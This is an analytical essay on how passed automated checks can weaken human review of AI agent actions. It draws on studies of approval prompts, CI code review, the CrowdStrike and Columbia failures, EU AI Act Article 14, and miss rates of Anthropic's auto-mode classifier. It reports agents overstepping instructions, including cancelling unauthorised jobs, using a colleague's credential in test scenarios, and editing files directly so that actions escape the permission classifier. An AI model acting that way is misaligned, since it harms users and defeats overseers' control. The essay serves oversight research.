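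Even with the most basic display, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The commands and people differed, but the setting probably matters too. The volunteers had nothing to do but review, made only 12 decisions after two practice trials, and saw a violation in half of them on average. A developer in the middle of a project may go for days without seeing one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

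The consequence statement was a little like the output of a simulation, but it gave no verdict. It told reviewers what the action would do and left them to compare that with the restriction. The statements shown to reviewers were always correct. In a separate test without people, the software behind them missed seven of 120 violations and reached no decision on another six, so a deployed version would sometimes give reviewers an incomplete account. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

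*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing people alongside an automated check. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

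When asked, participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven excessive ones, and participants who decided only on the actions the model sent them approved 46.1%. There is no sign that screening out eight harmless actions made the remaining prompts easier to take seriously, although it should have. The model sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, so nobody in this group faced a case where it had wrongly passed one.

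The group that wrote rules approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference between this group and the one that decided every action. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask", and 61% of those 31 approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the group that decided everything. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the groups, which doesn't support the idea that writing rules makes people feel already protected. It's also debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes, since someone may be happy for an assistant to buy $12 travel insurance they never requested.

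Better displays can also raise confidence without improving decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the third study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than those who missed one with the old display. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

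In the first of these studies, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

Oversight can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who did tasks alone on manipulative websites with people who supervised an agent doing them. The study counted letting the playback continue as approval, so a supervisor could approve by doing nothing. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

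### When the checks pass and the work is wrong

In the study closest to the storage example, reviewers did see a check pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automated tests that participants had to run before submitting it. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

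Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply stopped at the pass, as the number of cases that reached each stage shows:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
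| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28, including two who found it by another route |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose this defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. The engineer in the storage example could likewise rerun the simulator repeatedly and get the same pass, because it would use the same incomplete inventory. To find the problem, they would have to check a source the simulator had not used, such as the billing system's schedule.

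Some participants deferred to the tests. One recalled that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found the same habit outside the laboratory, where developers who struggled to review agents' code had begun to treat test results as guarantees that the code was correct.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task whose tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed.

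This study can't show how often passing tests caused participants to miss a hidden defect, because everyone who had one saw the tests pass, and some might have missed it without any tests. Skill also mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The participants were reviewing finished code that they could rerun, rather than approving an irreversible action.

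Reviewers may have to go through an agent's steps to find an error that a benchmark missed. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, following scientists who were testing agents on ordinary tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. The scientists discovered the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

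Someone glancing at the results would also have missed another error they described. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, while the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

From cases like these, Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only if they understand its limits and can see what it is doing, control it and step in soon enough. An approval prompt with "no harm predicted" beside it gives the engineer control and a chance to step in, but does very little to help them understand the agent's limits or see what it is doing. One laboratory's experience can't show how often reviewers succeed, and these scientists had made it their job to look for mistakes. But it does show that expert reviewers can catch mistakes that an automated test missed if they have the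 records and the time.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers of agent actions to see or not see a passing simulation result. Even research on how people decide whether to approve agent actions is very recent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier work on how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents.

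The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Reviewers would judge the same proposed actions under three conditions: no check, a check that shows a warning only when it predicts harm, and a check that prints "no harm predicted" on every action it passes. A few of the passed actions would be harmful. The researchers would record how often reviewers refused harmful and harmless actions, and whether they opened any other evidence before deciding. Harmful actions would have to be rare, or the reviewers would be more alert than they are at work.

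Until someone runs that experiment, the mammography experiments are the best substitute. They make it plausible that a false pass lowers the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, and that an explicit all-clear is worse than silence. But we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect. A radiologist can see the whole image, while an engineer often has to look for evidence elsewhere, and a pass could easily discourage that search more than it discourages a second look at an image. On the other hand, commands are sometimes much clearer than faint shadows on a mammogram, and an engineer who sees a command to erase a production database may ignore any reassurance.

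The size of the effect also depends on how good the review was beforehand. For illustration, if a false pass halved the refusal of harmful actions, roughly the drop that Alberdi and colleagues found for unmarked cancers, Anthropic's testers would go from stopping about 14 in 100 harmful actions to stopping 7. The volunteers with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study would go from 76 to 38. A misleading pass would therefore do the most damage among careful reviewers, because people who approve nearly everything already stop few harmful actions.

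## How does a passed check become a box to tick?

An engineer may mistake the record of a passed check for a review. If the company's rules also count the record as a review, every engineer will treat it as one, even those who know it isn't. This is a form of checkbox compliance, which means meeting a requirement by recording that someone took a step, whether or not the step served its purpose.

In the storage example, the company could get there like this:

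1. It adds the simulator as an aid. Engineers still investigate each deletion, and the simulator's output is one more thing to look at.
2. Someone adds a "simulation result" field to the deletion form, so that nobody forgets to run the simulator. The form won't submit while the field is empty.
3. A release rule says that a deletion may go ahead once the field reads "no harm predicted" and an engineer has clicked "approve".
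4. Managers start to track how long deletions wait for approval, and the slow engineers hear about it.
5. An auditor asks whether anyone reviewed the deletion that broke the billing job, and the company shows them the field.

Most of these steps are sensible on their own. The field makes the simulator harder to forget, and the rule stops people from deleting volumes with no check at all. But by the end, the company is using the simulator's output to judge whether anyone looked for other users of the volume.

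The evidence for this sequence comes from separate research on software review and workplace safety, and from investigations of two disasters. No study seems to follow one organisation through all of it.

### Reviewers write less once tests run automatically

Software teams took the first two steps years ago. On GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the project. Many projects also use continuous integration, a service that builds the software and runs its tests on each pull request. This could, in principle, free reviewers to discuss harder problems that tests can't detect.

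Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted one such service and found that developers discussed pull requests less afterwards. Khatami and Zaidman (2023), in *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*, summarise the drop as about one review comment per pull request. Cassee and colleagues found that a fall in the number of updates to pull requests could not explain the drop, so they concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

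Fewer review comments could be good or bad. A count can't show whether the tests made comments such as "this breaks the build" unnecessary, or whether a reviewer would have made the missing comments after reading the code for longer.

Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Gatekeepers*, asked developers about a similar change. They studied 1,194 projects that had adopted code review bots, which post the results of automated checks as comments. A typical bot reports test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. For each measure of activity *y*, such as the median number of human comments in a month, they fitted a model of this form:

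*y* = *α* + *β* × (month) + *γ* × (1 after adoption, 0 before) + *δ* × (months since adoption) + controls

Here *γ* is the immediate jump when a project adopts the bot, and *δ* is the change in the monthly trend. Comments on merged pull requests rose slightly at adoption and then declined month by month. Projects also merged more pull requests and rejected fewer. Attributing these changes to the bot assumes that nothing else relevant changed at adoption, which may be wrong if projects tend to adopt bots while reorganising in other ways.

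The researchers then asked 12 developers to explain these results. One remembered a maintainer (a developer who decides what to merge) who repeatedly had to point out missing tests. A bot later took over these reminders, and nothing of value was lost. Another developer thought that developers might become "a bit overdependent on bots". Eight mentioned greater confidence in the process, and one of them said that the developer is more convinced a change is "useful and valid" once the bots confirm it.

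Coverage doesn't justify that much confidence, because it shows only that a test ran a line of code, not that the line does the right thing or that anyone needed the change. The engineer in the storage example makes much the same unsupported inference.

The interviews also show how an aid turns into a requirement. One developer said that maintainers no longer had to argue with contributors about tests, because they could point to the failed status check. Another said that contributors now know that a change won't be accepted without a test. The requirement probably improved many contributions, and contributors argue less with a bot than with a person. But it also gave them a reason to write whatever test would make the check pass.

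Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't always withdraw after a check passes. In Rahman and Roy's *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), which covered about 578,000 builds from more than 1,000 projects, successful builds were associated with more participation in review, perhaps because people prefer to spend time on changes that already work. A pass can therefore attract reviewers as well as reassure them, and the net effect may depend on what the project expects them to do next.

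People could also review the tests themselves, since a faulty test produces a misleading pass. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) compared such reviews on GitHub with those on Gerrit, an older review platform. Reviewers on GitHub commented more on superficial improvements and focused less on finding defects. GitHub now automates many checks that reviewers used to make by hand, but the two platforms also differ in other ways, so the automation may not be the cause.

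### Records made for someone else

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, give a reason why it is normal for a company to offer a form field as proof of review. They use "safety work" for what an organisation does to manage safety, such as risk assessments, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. The safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations use evidence of safety work instead.

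A "Take 5", a brief hazard check that a worker makes before starting a task, is close to a pre-action check. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) pointed out that workers may do a Take 5 because they think it improves safety, but they write it down so that they can show someone later. A worker can produce this record without making any of the checks, for example by filling in the whole week's cards on Friday afternoon.

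Inspectors often have to rely on such records. A crew may use the right tools correctly one day and not the next, and nobody can watch all the time. Provan and Rae describe roadside crews so hard to find that their own employer has to phone the supervisor to ask where they are. Once the supervisor arrives, the work may look different. Regulators therefore end up regulating the safety work.

Someone auditing an agent has a similar problem. The state of the company's systems just before the deletion no longer exists, and the engineer may not remember what they looked at. The pass record remains and is easy to count.

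The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, because the systems are more practical to inspect. Organisations then have a reason to arrange their work so that it leaves traces an auditor can follow. At the storage company, this would favour a field with a fixed set of values over an engineer's rambling note about which teams they had phoned, even though the note is much better evidence of a review.

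These arguments about how organisations behave don't establish how often a record replaces the thing it is supposed to show. Rae and Provan also think that safety work can help prevent injuries, and that an organisation that did none would be unable to operate because it couldn't convince others that it was doing enough. A company may need some record of its deletions simply to get insurance or keep its customers.

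Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety professionals at work for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* and found that they often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. The official review of a fatal Nimrod aircraft crash made a related criticism of the aircraft's safety case. This suggests a test for the storage company. If nobody can say what the simulation field should change about a decision, the field has probably become a box to tick.

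### More to review, and less time to do it

The release rule in the storage example still requires an engineer's approval. How much this adds depends on how much time the engineer has.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to help analyse blog posts and Reddit threads, and built a theory of how coding agents change code review. Many of the practitioners they quote say that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers start to skim and eventually approve by reflex. One describes an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review per sprint, which leaves 24 minutes for each if a sprint is two weeks and the engineer does nothing else.

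Some practitioners also say that polished code makes reviewers less careful. If so, a passed check would be especially persuasive when the code already looks right. But the theory is built from opinions, some of them from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as something for others to test.

In their own GitHub data, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unchecked, which is good evidence against the idea that review simply disappears as agents spread.

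However, this figure only measures whether a human review took place. A reviewer who clicked "approve" after two seconds could count the same as one who spent an hour on the code. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. A research team can discuss this choice openly, but a company that counts approvals may make it without ever noticing.

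There is less direct evidence about managers judging reviewers on speed than about heavy workloads. Provan and Rae give an example from physical work. A job in a shallow confined space goes about two and a half times faster without equipment to stop falls. If managers plan the job at the faster speed and then insist on the equipment, the workers can't meet both demands. According to Provan, constantly pulling people back to the written requirements leads to "simulated compliance", with the real work done when nobody is watching.

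An engineer with a five-minute target and a duty to review carefully faces the same conflict. The simulation field lets them meet the target and still leave a record that looks like careful review.

One popular response is to review fewer changes. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample recommend requiring human sign-off only for material changes and leaving routine ones to automated validation. This can be better than making someone approve everything, since it saves their attention for the changes that need it. But a lot then depends on how changes are classified as routine. If a deletion counts as routine because it passed the simulator, the same result is used both to judge the deletion harmless and to exempt it from human review.

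### CrowdStrike: a validator with the wrong number

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. Its sensor, which watches customers' computers for attacks, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, such a fault crashed computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

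The cause was a small update that told the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. An automated validator had checked the update and passed it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
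2. During testing, the rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read the 21st input. All 12 automated test cases had this gap.
3. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April. They also had wildcards in the 21st field, and they worked.
4. On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, as the definition said, and passed the rule.
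5. Sensors tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already received it had crashed.

The validator failed in much the same way as the storage simulator. It correctly checked the rule against a description of the system, but the description was wrong.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for deploying the rules: the testing before the first release in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier rules. None of the three could show that the new rules were safe, because the tests and earlier releases had never used the 21st field and the validator was built on a wrong assumption about what the sensor would supply. More releases with wildcards in that field would have made the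 record look better without testing the part that failed.

The release process also treated two kinds of update differently. New sensor software went through automated and manual testing and then a gradual rollout, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. A validator checked detection rules, and customers had much less control over when they arrived. CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are configuration data rather than code, designed for responding quickly to new threats. The distinction is technically correct, but it was a poor predictor of how much damage an update could do.

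This is strong evidence for the step in the sequence where a pass becomes grounds for release, but much weaker evidence about human reviewers. Neither document says that anyone skipped a review because the validator had passed the rule, or that managers put reviewers under pressure. A person reading the new rule would probably have missed the problem anyway, because finding it meant comparing the rule with the sensor's code and counting the inputs. The pass took the place of another test, loading the new rule into the real sensor software before sending it to customers.

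CrowdStrike now runs such a test on every new rule. It also made the sensor check that an input exists before reading it, corrected the number of inputs, and introduced staged release. The test checks how the sensor behaves instead of relying on an assumption about it, so it would have caught the mismatch even if nobody had suspected one.

### Columbia: a model outside its test data

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

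While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of NASA and contractor engineers tried to estimate the damage. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) describes their main tool, an equation called Crater. It predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-protection tiles, and NASA mostly used it for small pieces of ice.

Engineers had compared Crater's predictions only with real impacts from projectiles of up to three cubic inches fired at single tiles. The team estimated that the foam could have been as large as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the largest test projectile. The Board's best estimate was 400 times the size of that projectile.

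Crater actually predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this for two reasons. Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and it did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which is harder to penetrate. Both points were true, but the first came from tests with projectiles far smaller than the foam. An equation that exaggerates the damage from a three-inch cube of ice could easily understate the damage from something the size of a suitcase.

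 Even that comparison is generous, since a three-inch cube has a volume of 27 cubic inches, nine times that of the largest test projectile.

The foam had actually hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material. The team had a similar method for that material, based on tests with ice. It indicated that ice would penetrate the edge at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment, but they did no further analysis of the leading edge.

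The limits of the analysis then faded as the result moved up through NASA on 24 January:

| Stage | Conclusion | What it included about Crater's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' slide | Test data suggest that Crater overstates tile damage | The strike is far outside the test data (in the last lines) |
| Manager's spoken summary to the mission's management team | Possibly significant tile damage, but no burn-through | "A lot of uncertainty" about the debris and the impact, but nothing about the test data |
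| Reply from the chair of that team | No safety issue for this flight | Nothing |

The manager also accurately called Crater the "official evaluation tool", but his listeners needed to know whether it worked for debris of this size. A field labelled "approved simulator: pass" would likewise show the tool's status without showing whether it works for the case being checked.

The analysis seems to have confirmed a decision to stop looking that managers had largely made already. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but the chair ended the effort to get them on 22 January, two days before she heard the result of the analysis. Managers already believed that foam was a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the flight. According to the Board, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

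This differs from the CrowdStrike case, where checkbox compliance meant trusting a pass that was wrong. At NASA, people turned a worrying output into a reassuring one, and the managers who received it had little reason to question it. Crater was also a tool for engineers to interpret, not an automated gate, so Columbia is better evidence of how people drop caveats than of how they respond to a pass.

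### No clear case with an AI agent yet

Neither disaster involved an AI agent. Investigators also wrote these reports because something had gone badly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often people rely on a pass without harm.

No public account of an agent incident from 2025 or 2026 seems to show clearly that someone relied on a passed pre-action check. The PocketOS deletion went through without confirmation, so nobody had a passed check to rely on.

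This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. To show that it had, an investigator would need to know that the check passed the action, that a person saw the result, and that the person would otherwise have looked further. Agents' logs rarely record more than the first. The validator's role at CrowdStrike is public only because the company chose to list its reasons.

### Article 14 and the duty to be aware

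The EU's AI Act is a rare law that mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable the people overseeing a system "to remain aware" of this bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

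The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies up a company's storage would probably be in neither group.

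Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty, which is meant to prevent people from relying on a passed check, as "a simple notification requirement". A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, and the company using the system could have its staff tick a box to confirm that they had read it.

Awareness of automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, teaching students about the bias did not significantly reduce the number of problems they missed when the aid was silent. If reviewers are similar, a warning will do little to prevent the errors that a false pass encourages.

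Many causes of automation bias are also outside the provider's control. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time they have to review them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address this bias too, at least where they control its causes. In the storage example, the company's five-minute target would then matter as much as the wording of the simulator's output.

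Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the narrow reading of the provider's duty. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a warning that changes nothing would not satisfy it. This seems the better reading, but it would be hard to enforce. One bad approval doesn't prove bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. A regulator would usually need many decisions and some independent way of knowing which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. A thousand approvals at two seconds each would be quite persuasive, but a reviewer who took two minutes might have spent them on something else.

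They propose that technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. The most rigorous version would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect regulators to find this too expensive to require everywhere. They suggest a checklist of causes and remedies instead. This would be better than a bare warning if it made companies change workloads or displays, but a company could fill it in as mechanically as any other checklist.

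European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score had played the decisive part in the final decision, even though someone at the bank formally had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if the provider and deployer had met their duties under the AI Act and made the reviewer aware of automation bias. This test is harder to satisfy by ticking a box, because it concerns what actually determined the outcome. But it covers only decisions about people, so it would not help with the storage volume.

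## How are a check's false negatives counted?

Anyone who relies on the storage simulator needs to know how often it passes something harmful, which can mean either of two measures. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the check passes. The harmful share of passes is the share of passed actions that are harmful. A check can miss a worrying share of harmful actions even when nearly all its passes are correct.

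### One in six or one in 2,900

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. The check misses 17% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, which are the rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode's original classifier. (The 20 is invented.) On average, the outcome would be:

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9,940.1 | 39.9 | 9,980 |
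| Total | 9,943.5 | 56.5 | 10,000 |

The check passes 3.4 of the 20 harmful actions, a false-negative rate of about one in six. Those 3.4 are among 9,943.5 passed actions, so only about one pass in 2,900 is harmful. An engineer could read this log for days without finding a wrong pass and conclude that the check hardly ever fails.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. The check here is 99.6% accurate. A check that passed every action would be 99.8% accurate, because it would raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 20 harmful actions.

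Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *m* the false-negative rate, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the check blocks. Then:

Harmful share of passes = *p* × *m* / [*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)]

The share of passed actions that are harmful therefore depends on the agent as well as the check. With the same check, if the agent proposed 200 harmful actions instead of 20, about one in 290 passed actions would be harmful. If the company switched to a more careful agent, the log would look better without any improvement in the check.

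An engineer who is about to approve a deletion should care about the share of passed deletions that are harmful, not the share of all passed actions, because most of the 10,000 actions are probably routine commands that could do little harm. If one volume deletion in 20 would do harm, and the check misses 17% of those, then about one passed deletion in 110 is harmful.

### What an audit of passes would find

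One way to look for misses is to draw passes at random from the log and investigate them. In the example, an audit of 300 passes has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one:

1 − (1 − 3.4/9,943.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

This assumes the auditor recognises the harmful action when they see it. If they recognise only half of such actions, the chance falls to about 5%. In a longer log with the same proportions, the auditor would have to investigate about 8,800 passes to have a 95% chance of drawing a harmful one.

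A clean audit is also weak evidence about the false-negative rate. If 1% of the passes were harmful, an auditor who sampled 300 of them would still find no harmful ones about 5% of the time. In this log, 1% would be about 99 harmful passes. The check blocked about 17 harmful actions, so it would have missed 86% of the total.

Auditors can find many more false negatives by choosing which passes to investigate. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's fast filter missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The slower stage cleared most of what the filter had flagged, which raised the miss rate to 17%. More than half of the misses were therefore actions that the filter had flagged and the slower stage had cleared.

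At these rates, the slower stage would clear about 810 actions in the example, about two of them harmful. An audit of 300 of these would have a slightly better than even chance of including a miss, compared with 10% for the random audit, which takes the same work. The log would have to record which actions the filter flagged, and the auditor would still need to sample the other passes occasionally for misses the filter never flagged.

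### Why misses go uncounted

A false alarm stops somebody's work, so they are likely to notice and complain. When a check misses an action it should have stopped, it records an ordinary pass and the agent carries on. Nobody has a reason to investigate that action unless something goes wrong, and even then someone has to trace the problem back to it.

That can be difficult when the harm comes late. The billing job in the storage example might fail three weeks after the deletion. By then, the engineer may have forgotten about the volume, and whoever investigates may suspect a recent change to the billing code. If the company looked for the simulator's misses only among incidents in the week after each deletion, it would count this deletion as a success.

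Suppose people notice a share *s* of the misses, but all of the harmful actions that the check blocks. The company would then calculate:

Apparent false-negative rate = *s* × *m* / (*s* × *m* + 1 − *m*)

A check's false-negative rate looks lower when a company follows up on fewer of the actions the check passed. If the true rate is 17% and people notice half the misses, the apparent rate is about 9%. If they notice one in ten, it is about 2%.

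Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Patients who test negative seldom get a more definitive test, so the first test appears to miss less disease than it does. In Gilbert and colleagues' mammography study, the software missed 6% of the cancers found at the original screening but a far larger share of those that doctors diagnosed later, so counting only the first group would have understated how often it missed cancer.

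AI developers partly solve this problem by running automated monitors over their own employees' use of agents. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), this is how Anthropic and OpenAI found many of the overeager actions they have described, in which an agent oversteps its instructions while trying to help. But independent researchers can't use this private data, and many openly released models have no such monitoring.

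Lim and Neo instead cut off a real, public coding session partway through and let a model continue it by playing the user and writing the tools' replies. This model steers the session towards a temptation for the agent. For instance, the agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's working one is in a nearby file. Another model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and scenarios invented from scratch as clearly less realistic.

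Researchers could use sessions like these to collect harmful actions for testing a check, although Lim and Neo tested only agents, not checks. The method can't estimate how often harmful actions occur in ordinary work, because its scenarios create the temptation. The agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the scenario.

### Miss rates for auto mode

Published false-negative rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The highest comes from a stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and the others come from Anthropic:

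| Harmful cases | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions by agents | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after fixes | Not published | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues' unsafe actions | 142 | 81% |
| Those of Ji and colleagues' unsafe actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 70% |

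The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because agents proposed those actions during employees' real work. But it comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, or two to six harmful passes in the worked example.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it had been flagged afterwards. A harmful action that an employee approved and nobody ever noticed could not be in the set. Actions that people notice are probably also easier for a classifier to detect, so the true rate could well be higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the classifier would see. The classifier's design therefore partly fits the cases used to test it, which may have made the result a little too favourable.

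In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. Better prediction of consequences would not have prevented these misses. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

The 5.7% figure has a much narrower interval, from about 4% to 7%, because it comes from 1,000 cases. However, it measures how the classifier handles one kind of generated attack, and a larger sample wouldn't make those attacks more like an agent's accidental actions.

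Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

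This is good evidence that the fixes also worked on attacks Anthropic had not seen. But the fall from 12% to 7% was measured across the unseen and shared attacks together, so the miss rate for unseen attacks alone may be higher than 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

### The stress test in which auto mode missed 81%

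Ji and colleagues studied how auto mode handles requests whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not. They wrote 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how exactly they named the target, how many things they could affect, and how important the affected system was.

For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. If the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", cancelling a colleague's similarly named job counted as unsafe. The agent worked in an isolated container and made 253 attempts to change something, of which a model classified 142 as unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%).

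This false-negative rate is much worse than the 17% on Anthropic's set, partly because the unauthorised targets were deliberately similar to the authorised ones. To tell them apart, the classifier would often have needed to know who owned a job or file, but auto mode withholds the tool outputs that would contain this information. The actions in Anthropic's set were probably easier to identify because somebody had recognised them as going too far.

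Ji and colleagues also counted as misses actions that were never sent to the classifier. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project without checking them, and the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list directly. These edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. This is a gap for projects that control their infrastructure through such files, but in many companies, editing a local list would not delete anything from the cloud.

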